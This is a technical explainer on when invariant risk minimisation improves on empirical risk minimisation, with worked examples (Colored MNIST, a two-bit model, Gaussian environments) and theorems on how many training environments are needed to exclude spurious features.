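# When invariant risk minimisation fails to beat empirical risk minimisation: limits from few environments and finite data

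## What invariant risk minimisation asks for and how it differs from ordinary training

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a machine-learning model on data from several sources, such as different hospitals, so that the model relies only on patterns that hold in all of them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for situations where a model will be used on data unlike its training data. The standard alternative, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the data from all the sources and chooses the model with the lowest average error. ERM is simpler and often does well, so the practical question is when IRM improves on it enough to justify the added complexity.

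In the standard example, most of the cows in a collection of photographs stand on green pasture and most of the camels stand on sand. A neural network can reach a low training error by labelling green pictures "cow" and beige pictures "camel", but it will then mislabel a cow on a beach. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) describes how this can happen even when the training data include a few cows on beaches. The network learns the colour rule, which fits most of the pictures, and memorises the exceptions one by one, so training error falls to zero while the network still relies on colour.

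This is a thought experiment, but it has a real precedent. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed the output of a commercial image tagger on three photographs of cows. The tagger recognised the cow on a pasture, missed the animal in one beach scene, and labelled it only as "mammal" in another. Camels were added to the example later. The paper's main experiment used images from wildlife cameras. A species classifier had an error rate of 19.06% at camera locations in its training data and 41.04% at new locations.

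### Environments, risk and features

An environment is one source of data with its own probability distribution. Environment $e$ supplies pairs of an input $X^e$ and a label $Y^e$. Practitioners usually shuffle the data from all environments together before splitting it into training and test sets, which discards the record of where each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that this record is the most useful information available. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on pasture and 90% in another's, the link between cows and green backgrounds is strong in both countries but varies between them, while the shape of a cow stays the same.

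The risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is a loss function such as the squared error. ERM minimises the sum of these risks over the training environments $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$, with averages over the actual examples standing in for the expectations. IRM aims at a harder target, the out-of-distribution risk, which is the worst risk over a much larger set $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ of environments, most of them absent from training:

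$$R^{OOD}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f)$$

A feature of the input is invariant if its relation to the label is the same in every environment, and spurious if that relation changes. Some papers, such as *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026), use the terms "stable feature" and "shortcut" instead. Raw inputs rarely list their features separately. An image, for example, is a grid of pixels, and no single pixel is the "shape" or the "background". So the model first applies a representation $\Phi$, a function that turns the raw input $x$ into features, and then a classifier $w$ that turns those features into a prediction $w(\Phi(x))$. Ideally, $\Phi$ keeps the shape and drops the background.

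A small regression problem from Arjovsky and colleagues shows why ERM does not do this by itself. Each arrow below means "the right-hand side generates the left-hand side":

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

So $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. Least-squares regression on both inputs gives $X_1$ the weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the weight $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. These weights are 0.09 and 0.91 at $\sigma^2=10$, and 0.05 and 0.95 at $\sigma^2=20$. They predict well in the training environments because $X_2$ differs from $Y$ by noise of variance 1, while $X_1$ differs by noise of variance 10 or 20. But $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ also contains environments in which an intervention sets $X_2$ to, say, a million,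 and any weight on $X_2$ then causes a very large error. Only the predictor $\hat{Y} = X_1$ has a finite worst-case risk, and regression on $X_1$ alone produces it whatever the value of $\sigma^2$.

Two obvious repairs fail on this example. The first is to minimise the worst risk among the training environments instead of the average. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under mild technical conditions, the solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, and every such average still leads to a large weight on $X_2$. The second is to look for features with the same distribution in every environment, a common strategy when adapting a model from one dataset to another. This would reject $X_1$, whose variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

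### The objective

IRM looks instead for a representation on which a single classifier is the best possible one in every training environment at once. As a constrained optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le R^e(v \circ \Phi) \text{ for every classifier } v \text{ and every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}$$

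Without its constraint, IRM is the same as ERM, so IRM can never achieve a lower training risk than ERM over the same class of models. It gives up some accuracy on the training environments, on the assumption that this accuracy would not have carried over to other environments.

The constraint has a plainer reading. For squared error and for cross-entropy (the usual loss in classification), the best classifier on top of a representation predicts the average label given the value of that representation. One classifier can therefore be optimal everywhere only if those averages agree:

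$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e)=h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'})=h]$$

This must hold for every pair of environments and every value $h$ that occurs in both. If two environments never produce the same value of the representation, the condition does not constrain that pair. For cross-entropy with an unrestricted classifier, Lopez-Paz writes the same requirement as conditional independence, $Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$, where $E$ is the identity of the environment. This means that, given the representation, knowing which environment an example came from does not help predict its label.

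A representation that discards the whole input satisfies the invariance condition whenever the average label is the same in every environment, but it is useless for prediction. The objective therefore also minimises risk among the predictors that satisfy this condition. The intended solution is the optimal invariant predictor, the best predictor that uses all the invariant features and no spurious ones.

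### From the objective to a usable penalty

The problem is very hard to solve in this form because checking the constraint in one environment means finding the best classifier there. This is itself a minimisation, and it would have to be repeated every time $\Phi$ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues avoided this with a version called IRMv1, whose derivation takes three steps.

Many pairs of representation $\Phi$ and classifier $w$ give the same predictor. For example, doubling the output of $\Phi$ and halving $w$ changes nothing. One can therefore fix $w$ in advance and adjust only $\Phi$. IRMv1 sets $w$ to the number 1, so the representation outputs a single number and is itself the whole predictor. For linear classifiers, this loses no generality, because a predictor passes the invariance test with a many-dimensional linear classifier exactly when it passes with a scalar one. IRM with the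 classifier restricted to multiplication by one number is called scalar IRM.

**Replace optimality by a zero gradient.** The constraint now says that multiplying the predictions by 1 is at least as good, in each environment, as multiplying them by any other number $w$. Squared error and cross-entropy are both convex in $w$, so a point where the slope is zero is a minimum. The constraint becomes

$$\nabla_{w|w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) = 0 \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}$$

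With the loss $\tfrac12(\hat y - y)^2$, this becomes $\mathbb{E}[(\Phi(X^e) - Y^e)\,\Phi(X^e)] = 0$, which means that multiplying all the predictions by a common factor would not lower the loss in any environment.

**Turn the constraint into a penalty.** Instead of insisting on a gradient of exactly zero, IRMv1 adds its squared size to the risk:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w|w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

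The penalty weight $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between accuracy and invariance. At $\lambda = 0$ the objective is ERM, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit it approaches scalar IRM.

The penalty uses the gradient rather than the distance between $w$ and the best classifier in each environment because the distance can be discontinuous at the invariant solution. Arjovsky and colleagues tested the distance penalty on the regression example, with a representation that multiplies $X_2$ by a number $c$. The invariant solution is at $c=0$, but for any tiny non-zero $c$ the least-squares coefficient becomes enormous to compensate, so the distance penalty is discontinuous at $c=0$. The gradient penalty is smooth and has its minimum there. It is still non-convex in general, so the result can depend on where training starts.

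Squaring the noisy gradient from a small random batch of data overstates the penalty on average, because the noise gets squared too. The original implementation avoids this by multiplying gradients from two separate batches of the same environment.

### Three ways for a feature to mislead

Whether invariant risk minimisation is needed depends on how the spurious feature becomes associated with the label. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents the possibilities as causal diagrams. Let $X_1$ be the shape of the animal, $X_2$ the background, and $\varepsilon$ the part of the label $Y$ that the shape doesn't explain, so that $Y = f(X_1) + \varepsilon$ for some function $f$.

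| Kind of shift | Diagram | How $X_2$ arises |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $X_1 \rightarrow Y \qquad X_2$ | independently of $\varepsilon$ |
| Confounding | $X_1 \rightarrow Y \leftarrow \varepsilon \rightarrow X_2$ | $\varepsilon$ plus noise that varies by environment |
| Anti-causal dependence | $X_1 \rightarrow Y \rightarrow X_2$ | $Y$ plus noise that varies by environment |

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes between environments while the label's dependence on the full input stays the same. The background may still be correlated with the label in the data (someone may have selected mostly cows on grass), but it adds no information about the label once the shape is known. Under confounding, a hidden factor influences both the feature and the label. Suppose a hospital's sickest patients are more likely to have a certain disease and to be scanned on a portable machine.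 The look of a portable scan then gives information about the disease beyond what is visible in the lungs, and how much it gives depends on how that hospital uses its machines. Under anti-causal dependence, the label produces the feature, as when a doctor who already suspects the diagnosis marks the film.

In the last two cases the spurious feature improves prediction inside each training environment, so ERM uses it regardless of the amount of data. Under covariate shift, the feature gives no such improvement when data are plentiful. The cow example is therefore a slightly odd way to motivate IRM. If people labelled the pictures by looking at them, the relation between picture and label is much the same everywhere, and the example belongs under covariate shift. The original paper partly acknowledges this in its closing dialogue, where two students agree that ERM has a good chance of succeeding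 when the task is to predict human annotations.

### Colored MNIST

The standard test case for IRM, Colored MNIST, therefore uses anti-causal dependence. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from MNIST, a collection of grey images of handwritten digits. They gave each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, then flipped that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label. They coloured each image red or green according to its final label, but swapped the colour with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other, and 0.9 in the test environment.

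The label noise is there to make colour a better predictor than the digit during training. Predicting from the digit is right 75% of the time in every environment, while predicting from colour is right 80% or 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time at test. Ahuja and colleagues calculated how much the probability of a label given the same image changes between environments. When the digit indicates label 1 and the colour indicates label 0, the probability that the label is 1 is 0.25 in the environment where colour is wrong 10% of the time, 0.43 where it is wrong 20% of the time, and 0.96 in the test environment.

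In the original experiment, ERM reached 17.1% test accuracy and IRM 66.9%, close to the 73.0% of a network given only grey images. The comparison somewhat favours IRM. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) note in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that IRM's training settings were chosen partly by performance in the test environment, while ERM's were chosen arbitrarily.

### The two-bit version, worked through

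To avoid the complications of neural networks, Kamath and colleagues reduced the problem to two bits. The label $Y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The digit bit $X_1$ differs from $Y$ with probability 0.25. The colour bit $X_2$ differs from $Y$ with probability 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other, and 0.9 at test. A predictor is then a table of four numbers, so one can find the ERM and IRM solutions by hand.

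With squared loss, ERM predicts the average label for each combination of bits in the pooled training data. When the pool contains equal amounts of data from each environment, colour is wrong 15% of the time. Both bits are right with probability $0.75 \times 0.85 = 0.6375$ and both are wrong with probability $0.25 \times 0.15 = 0.0375$, so when both bits are +1 the average label is $(0.6375 - 0.0375)/(0.6375+0.0375) = 0.8889$. When the digit bit is +1 and the colour bit is −1, the same reasoning gives $(0.1125-0.2125)/(0.1125+0.2125) = -0.3077$, so the prediction has the same sign as the colour bit.

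Only two predictors are truly invariant here, so IRM must choose between one that always outputs zero and one that depends on the digit bit alone. It chooses the second, which has the lower risk. The average label when the digit bit is +1 is $0.75-0.25 = 0.5$.

| Digit bit | Colour bit | ERM prediction | IRM prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.8889 | 0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.3077 | 0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.3077 | −0.5 |
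| −1 | −1 | −0.8889 | −0.5 |

The losses below are half the mean squared error.

| Environment | ERM | IRM | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, colour wrong 10% of the time | 0.167 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Training, colour wrong 20% of the time | 0.269 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Test, colour wrong 90% of the time | 0.985 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

ERM clearly does better than IRM in both training environments. At test time, IRM's loss is unchanged, but ERM's is almost double that of a predictor that ignores the input, and ERM predicts the wrong sign 90% of the time.

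The gradient penalty distinguishes the two tables, but only weakly. For squared loss the gradient is $\mathbb{E}[f^2] - \mathbb{E}[fY]$. For the IRM table this is $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$ in every environment, regardless of the colour bit. For the ERM table it is −0.042 in the first training environment and +0.042 in the second. Scaling the predictions up by about 7% would minimise the loss in the first environment, and scaling them down by about 8% would minimise it in the second, but the two gradients cancel exactly in the pooled data. The squared gradient is only 0.0018 in each environment, while ERM's training losses add up to 0.436 and IRM's to 0.75, so the ERM table has the better IRMv1 score until $\lambda$ passes roughly 87. This probably helps explain why penalty weights in this literature look so extreme. On Colored MNIST, Ahuja and colleagues searched among values from 10,000 to 100,000.

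### What the ideal case takes for granted

IRM succeeds here because the colour bit is wrong at different rates in the two training environments. If the rate had been 0.1 in both, the average label for each combination of digit and colour would also have been the same in both, so a table that uses colour would have counted as invariant and IRM would have chosen it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right nuisance factors. Splitting one dataset at random into two environments does not help, because both halves follow the same distribution. Two environments are also not always enough, and in the linear theory the number required can grow with the dimension of the input.

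The calculation also used exact probabilities, which are never available in practice. In a finite sample, the digit bit might be wrong 24.5% of the time in one environment and 25.5% in another, and then even the digit fails a strict test of invariance. When Kamath and colleagues tried error rates like these with three training environments, scalar IRM predicted zero for every input. Lopez-Paz calls the IRM problem "doubly underspecified" because environments are missing and examples are finite, and concedes that the evidence that IRM is better than ERM "was limited".

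The remaining assumption is that the penalty can identify invariant predictors, which would matter even with unlimited data from every environment. IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the predictions by a common factor would help, whereas full invariance requires that no function of the representation do better in any environment. Every invariant predictor passes the scalar check, but others may pass too. Arjovsky and colleagues noted this possibility and left open whether such predictors would cause problems. Scalar IRM selects the same table as full IRM when label noise is 0.25, but at 0.1 it can select one that does worse than ERM at test.

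## Theory with unlimited data: how many environments are needed

Theorists usually begin by assuming that each environment has unlimited data and that the optimiser finds the exact minimum of the IRM objective. The only remaining limit is the number of environments, $E$. For linear models, IRM generally needs more environments than the data have spurious dimensions. A theorem for non-linear models looks even more discouraging, but it is easy to overinterpret.

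### Why each environment helps

For a linear predictor $v^\top x$ with $d$ inputs, the zero-gradient condition from the previous section takes this form in each environment $e$:

$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0$$

Each environment therefore contributes one equation in $d$ unknowns. Arjovsky and colleagues pointed out that, with squared loss, the solutions form an ellipsoid that passes through $v=0$, the predictor that ignores the input. A predictor that is invariant across several environments must lie on all of their ellipsoids, and each additional ellipsoid usually lowers the dimension of the set of shared solutions by one. As long as a continuum of solutions remains, IRM picks the one with the lowest risk, which usually relies on spurious features because they lower the training risk.

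The regression example from the previous section is small enough to solve completely. There $X_1$ causes $Y$, $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ differs between environments. For a predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$, the equation becomes

$$\sigma^2\,(a^2+2ab+2b^2-a-2b) + b^2 = 0$$

With one environment, every point on this ellipse counts as invariant, including the ordinary least-squares solution with its large weight on $X_2$. With two environments, at $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$, both equations hold only if the bracket and $b^2$ are zero, which leaves the points $(a,b)=(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$. The IRM solution is $(1,0)$, the correct answer, because it has the lower risk. A third value of $\sigma^2$ would not rule out either point, since both satisfy the equation for every $\sigma^2$.

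### The original linear theorem

Arjovsky and colleagues also proved a guarantee for linear models of any dimension. They assumed that the label depends linearly on some invariant features $Z_1$, plus noise that is independent of those features:

$$Y^e = Z_1^e \cdot \gamma + \epsilon^e, \qquad X^e = S(Z_1^e, Z_2^e)$$

The learner sees only $X^e$, a linear scrambling of $Z_1$ with spurious features $Z_2$, which may be correlated with the noise in any way. Now take a representation $\Phi$ of rank $r$, which means that it keeps $r$ independent combinations of the $d$ inputs. If $\Phi$ gives an invariant predictor across the training environments, the same predictor is invariant across all possible environments, provided that there are more than

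$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments and that these lie in "linear general position". This second condition requires that, for every non-zero vector $x$, the vectors $\mathbb{E}[X^eX^{e\top}]x - \mathbb{E}[X^e\epsilon^e]$ from the different environments span more than $d-r$ dimensions. Roughly, the environments have to differ from one another in enough directions. Arjovsky and colleagues showed that exceptions are rare, in the sense that they have measure zero.

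For $d=100$ inputs the numbers are as follows.

| Rank $r$ | $d-r+d/r$ | Fewest environments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199 | 200 |
| 10 | 100 | 101 |
| 50 | 52 | 53 |
| 90 | 11.1 | 12 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 |

A high-rank representation needs fewer environments because its classifier has to be optimal along many directions at once, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Arjovsky and colleagues found this encouraging because such a representation also discards less information.

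However, IRM does not choose its representation by rank. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) pointed out that no result connects the rank in the theorem to the solution of the IRM objective, so the theorem guarantees nothing about that solution.

A short calculation shows how serious this gap is. Suppose a predictor passes the test in $E$ environments. Its representation only has to discard the directions of the $E$ risk gradients, so a representation of rank at least $d-E$ always exists. With $d=100$ and $E=60$ this guarantees rank 40, but for rank 40 the theorem requires more than 62.5 environments. The guaranteed rank is too low for every $E$ below $d$, because substituting $r=d-E$ turns the requirement into more than $E + d/(d-E)$ environments. The theorem then covers a predictor only if its gradients are linearly dependent, which the objective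 does not encourage. With $d=100$, it covers every non-zero predictor only when there are at least 200 environments, because rank 1 is then enough.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also objected that the bound grows with the number of raw inputs, so a set of images would need more environments at a higher resolution even if the pictures showed nothing new. They added that Arjovsky and colleagues had proved no lower bound, which left open whether IRM might do well with far fewer environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had called their own theorem pessimistic and noted that two environments were often enough in their experiments, as they are in the two-bit model.

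### An exact threshold in a Gaussian model

To settle the matter in at least one case, Rosenfeld and colleagues studied a specific model of the data. The label $y$ is $+1$ with a fixed probability $\eta$ and $-1$ otherwise. Given the label, nature draws $d_c$ invariant features and $d_e$ spurious features from Gaussian distributions:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

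The mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ are the same in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ vary. The learner observes $x=f(z_c,z_e)$, where $f$ mixes the features without losing information. For example, $z_c$ could be the shape of an animal and $z_e$ the background.

If $f$ is linear and the learner uses linear representations, there is a sharp threshold. Minimising the IRM objective exactly gives the optimal invariant predictor when the following condition holds, and only then:

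$$E > d_e$$

The theorem also assumes that the means and variances avoid certain coincidences, which randomly chosen values avoid with probability one. With 10 invariant and 90 spurious dimensions, the threshold is 91 environments, compared with 101 from the earlier theorem at rank 10. The threshold no longer depends on the number of pixels.

The reason for the threshold is easiest to see with a single spurious feature $t = u^\top z_e$, where $u$ is a direction of length 1. Given the label, $t$ has mean $y\,u^\top\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. When the two labels are equally common, the log-odds of the label given $t$ are

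$$2\,\frac{u^\top\mu_e}{\sigma_e^2}\,t$$

The best classifier on $t$ is therefore the same in every environment if the ratio $u^\top\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$ has the same value, $\tilde\mu$, in all of them. This gives $E$ linear equations in $d_e$ unknowns. If $E \le d_e$ and the means are linearly independent, the equations have a solution. The learner can then add $t$ to the invariant features and still satisfy the invariance constraint, and the extra information makes its risk strictly lower than that of the optimal invariant predictor. So the minimum of the IRM objective uses spurious features. Once $E$ exceeds $d_e$, there are more equations than unknowns, and only representations that drop $z_e$ altogether satisfy the constraint.

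Rosenfeld and colleagues checked this on simulated data with 3 invariant and 6 spurious dimensions. The invariant features alone gave 71.9% accuracy, while the spurious features allowed 99.8% as long as their correlations held. With fewer than six environments, IRM performed about as well as ERM and failed just as badly when the experimenters reversed the spurious means. With seven or more, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor. At exactly six, it sometimes found the invariant solution, perhaps because the competing solution is then a single point that an optimiser can easily miss. Training often collapsed to the ERM solution until the experimenters found a penalty weight and learning rate that worked across all five runs.

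Rosenfeld and colleagues doubted that $E > d_e$ is a realistic demand. For complex data, they expected fewer environments than invariant dimensions, and far more spurious dimensions than either. A study with data from five hospitals would meet the condition only if the hospitals differed in at most four spurious dimensions.

### A worked example with two environments

Suppose there are two environments and two spurious dimensions, with spurious means $(3,1)$ in the first environment and $(1,3)$ in the second. There is also one invariant feature with mean $y$. All variances are 1, so the invariant feature's strength (mean divided by standard deviation) is 1. The labels are balanced.

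Take the direction $u=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The projections of the two means are

$$\frac{3+1}{\sqrt2} = \frac{1+3}{\sqrt2} = 2.83$$

The feature $t=u^\top z_e$ therefore has the same relation to the label in both environments, and one classifier, with log-odds $5.66\,t$, is optimal in both. Its error rate is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $-2.83$, which is about 0.2%. The spurious feature thus satisfies IRM's invariance constraint and predicts the label more accurately than the invariant feature alone, which has an error rate of 16%.

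If the spurious means reverse to $(-3,-1)$ and $(-1,-3)$ at test time, the classifier on $t$ is wrong 99.8% of the time, while the classifier on the invariant feature is still wrong only 16% of the time.

ERM and IRM choose the same predictor in this example. When the pooled data contain equal amounts from both environments, the other spurious direction, $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, does not help predict $y$, because its mean is $1.41y$ in one environment and $-1.41y$ in the other. ERM therefore learns the log-odds $2z_c + 5.66\,t$. This predictor also satisfies the invariance constraint, and no predictor has a lower average risk, so it is the IRM solution too. It misclassifies 0.13% of examples in training and 99% after the reversal.

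Adding a third environment with spurious mean $(2,-1)$ makes $t$ fail the test. The projection on $u$ is only 0.71 there, so the best classifier multiplies $t$ by 1.41 instead of 5.66. With equal variances, a linear feature passes only if its mean is the same in all three environments, so a spurious direction would have to be orthogonal to the differences between the means, $(2,-2)$ and $(1,2)$. Those two vectors span the whole plane, so no spurious direction passes. IRM therefore uses only the invariant feature and has an error rate of 16% in every environment.

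The general version of this failure is a separate theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues. If $E\le d_e$ and the spurious means are linearly independent, there is a predictor that uses only spurious features, passes the test, and has a lower error rate than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where

$$\sigma_e\,\tilde\mu > \frac{\lVert\mu_c\rVert}{\sigma_c}$$

The left side is the strength of the spurious feature (2.83 in the example), and the right side is the strength of the invariant features. A second condition matters only if the labels are very unbalanced.

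In simulations with random means and unit variances, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the left side was close to $\sqrt{d_e-E}$. If the invariant features have a typical strength of $\sqrt{d_c}$, the spurious-only predictor keeps its advantage until $E$ reaches about $d_e-d_c$. With 100 spurious and 10 invariant dimensions, its strength would fall slowly, from about 9.5 at 10 environments to 7.1 at 50 and 3.2 at 90, where the invariant features would first match it.

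### The non-linear theorem

Neural networks are not linear, so a similar count for non-linear representations would be useful. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to show that each environment again removes one degree of freedom, but found no condition under which they could prove it. (Ahuja and colleagues later obtained a guarantee for polynomial models, using a number of environments that grows as a power of the number of features.) Rosenfeld and colleagues argued that this hope was mistaken. They constructed a predictor that looks invariant on nearly all the training data and behaves like ERM almost everywhere else.

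The construction relies on the fact that a sample from a high-dimensional Gaussian, with unit variance in each of $d_e$ dimensions, almost always lies about $\sqrt{d_e}$ from its mean. It places a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$, with $\epsilon$ greater than 1, around each training mean $\mu_e$ and around $-\mu_e$, the mean for examples with the opposite label. These balls contain nearly all the training data. The representation outputs only the invariant features inside the balls and adds the spurious features outside them. The final classifier is the one that ERM would learn.

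For unit variances, the theorem makes four claims about this predictor. They use the quantity

$$p = \exp\left(-\frac{d_e\,\min(\epsilon-1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2)}{8}\right)$$

1. The average gradient penalty is at most of order $p^2$, multiplied by a factor that grows with $d_e$ and with the squared length of the spurious means. If $p$ is tiny, the penalty is practically zero.
2. The predictor agrees with the optimal invariant predictor on at least a fraction $1-p$ of the training distribution, and with ERM on the rest.
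3. In a new environment whose spurious mean is at least $(\sqrt\epsilon+\delta)\sqrt{d_e}$ away from every $\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$, the predictor agrees with ERM on at least a fraction $1-q$ of the inputs, where $q = \frac{2E}{\sqrt\pi\,\delta}e^{-\delta^2}$.
4. Suppose that the new mean also points strongly enough against the training means, and that the spurious part of the ERM classifier is reasonably predictive in each training environment. The predictor is then wrong on more than 97.5% of inputs, minus $q$.

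At $\epsilon=2$ the formula for $p$ simplifies to $e^{-d_e/8}$. With 40 spurious dimensions, $p$ is 0.0067, so up to 0.7% of the training data may fall outside the balls. With 400 dimensions, $p$ is about $2\times10^{-22}$, so a training set of a billion examples would almost certainly have no points outside them. No realistic amount of data could then distinguish the constructed predictor from the optimal invariant one.

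The formula for $q$ gives a very cautious estimate of how different the new environment must be. With five training environments, $\delta$ has to be about 3 before $q$ falls to 0.02%, and for $d_e=400$ this puts the new mean at a distance of 88 from the training means. Simple geometry gives a much smaller figure. If the new mean is at a distance $D$ from a training mean, samples from the new environment typically lie about $\sqrt{D^2+d_e}$ from that training mean. With $D=25$ this is 32, which is outside a ball of radius 28.3 around it. A moderate change is therefore enough to switch the predictor back to ERM. An exact reversal of one training mean is not enough, because the construction also includes a ball around $-\mu_e$, where the predictor stays invariant.

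This proves that a bad predictor with a nearly perfect score exists, but not that training finds it. With a finite penalty weight $\lambda$, the reduction in risk from using spurious features outside the balls is roughly proportional to the share of data there, while the penalty is proportional to the square of that share. So when $d_e$ is large, the bad predictor can score better than the optimal invariant predictor, but only by an amount of order $p$ at most. When no training example falls outside the balls, the training loss does not push the optimiser towards the bad predictor or away from it. The outcome depends on what kind of function the network and the optimiser tend to produce, which the theorem does not address.

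Rosenfeld and colleagues also extended the argument to several methods related to IRM, including one that penalises differences in risk between environments. A similar construction would work against almost any method that judges a predictor only by its behaviour on training data. They concluded that IRM fundamentally does not improve on ERM in this setting, which is a stronger claim than an existence proof can support. They did refute the idea that having enough environments is sufficient to guarantee invariance for unrestricted non-linear models.

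### Methods that need fewer environments

The linear threshold arises partly because IRM tests only the average label given the features. It does not use the means and covariances of the inputs, even though these reveal the spurious directions in the Gaussian model.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, built two methods on this observation. The first, ISR-Mean, averages the positive examples in each environment. If the linear mixing is $x = Az_c + Bz_e$, this average is $A\mu_c + B\mu_e$. The invariant part $A\mu_c$ is the same in every environment, so subtracting one environment's average from another's leaves $B(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})$, which lies in the spurious directions. With $d_e+1$ environments in general position, these differences span all the spurious directions. ISR-Mean removes those directions and runs ERM on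 what is left.

ISR-Mean needs as many environments as IRM, but it avoids IRM's non-convex optimisation. The larger saving comes from the other method, ISR-Cov, which compares covariances. Among the positive examples in environment $e$, the covariance is $\sigma_c^2AA^\top + \sigma_e^2BB^\top$. Subtracting the covariances of environments 1 and 2 gives

$$(\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)\,BB^\top$$

and this matrix identifies the whole spurious subspace at once. Two environments are enough, whatever the value of $d_e$, as long as their spurious variances differ.

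In the worked example above, both variances were 1, so ISR-Cov could not have identified the spurious features from the two environments. If the spurious variance in the second environment is 4 instead, the difference in variance between the environments is $-3$ in each spurious coordinate and 0 in the invariant one, and ISR-Cov removes exactly the spurious features. IRM still fails on these two environments because its criterion does not use this difference. The direction $(-0.09, 1.00)$ has a mean-to-variance ratio of 0.72 in both, so IRM can lower its risk by adding this spurious feature to the invariant one.

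Wang and colleagues tested both methods on synthetic data with 5 invariant and 5 spurious dimensions and 10,000 examples per environment. On a task close to the Gaussian model, the methods matched the optimal invariant predictor once they had more than five environments, and IRM needed more. When the spurious variances differed, ISR-Cov matched it with as few as two environments. They also applied the methods to features from trained neural networks, where the theory does not strictly hold. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, ISR-Cov raised an ERM network's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background from 62.9% to 82.5%. For a network already trained to improve accuracy on the worst combination, the gain was only 0.2 points, from 90.8% to 91.0%.

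With finite data, ISR-Cov becomes unreliable when the variances are close, because sampling noise hides the difference. Both methods also require the number of invariant dimensions, which must be given or estimated from the data.

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, had earlier studied a version of the Gaussian model in which the covariance of the spurious features in each environment is an arbitrary covariance matrix plus a random matrix $G_eG_e^\top$, where the entries of $G_e$ are independent standard normals. The random part makes it very unlikely that spurious covariances agree across environments by chance.

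IRM can still fail despite this extra variety. Each environment again gives an ellipsoid through the origin, now in the space of spurious directions. Chen and colleagues proved that $d_e$ or fewer such ellipsoids with linearly independent means always share at least one point besides the origin. That point is a spurious feature that passes IRM's test. Whether IRM selects it depends on its risk, so the result shows that IRM can fail below the threshold, not that it always does.

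The result for ERM is also conditional. If a linear classifier is accurate enough in every training environment, it must be wrong at least half the time when the spurious means reverse. For an invariant feature of strength 1 and unit variances, the accuracy threshold is about 97.7%, which the invariant feature cannot reach alone. The ERM predictor in the worked example was well above this threshold, with 99.87% accuracy in training.

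The alternative that Chen and colleagues proposed splits the environments into separate groups and uses a new group in each round. Each round finds the largest set of remaining directions along which the covariance of the inputs, given the label, is the same across that group, and discards the rest. It always keeps the invariant directions. Spurious directions might match across one small group, but they are unlikely to match again across a new one. Each round removes at least about half of them, so removing a thousand spurious dimensions takes around ten rounds.

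The number of environments per round is constant apart from logarithmic factors, so the total grows roughly with the logarithm of $d_e$ rather than $d_e$ itself. The theorem does not specify the constants, so we cannot tell from it whether the total would be 30 environments or 300. The logarithmic rate is also not the best possible in this model, since an appendix by Chen and colleagues describes a method much like ISR-Cov that needs only two environments. They call this method "extremely brittle" because it depends so closely on the assumed model.

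Their experiments support the theory within its assumptions. On Gaussian data with 3 invariant and 32 spurious dimensions, iterative feature matching had the highest test accuracy for the same number of environments. They also built a digit-recognition task with twelve training environments, adding a row of noise that was correlated with the digit. With a three-layer network, ERM reached 56.0% and IRM 56.1%, while a related method that matches means and covariances at every layer reached 77.9%. However, the design favours matching, because for a given digit the noise had the same mean in every training environment and only its covariance changed, which covariance matching detects. The experimenters also chose every method's settings by test accuracy.

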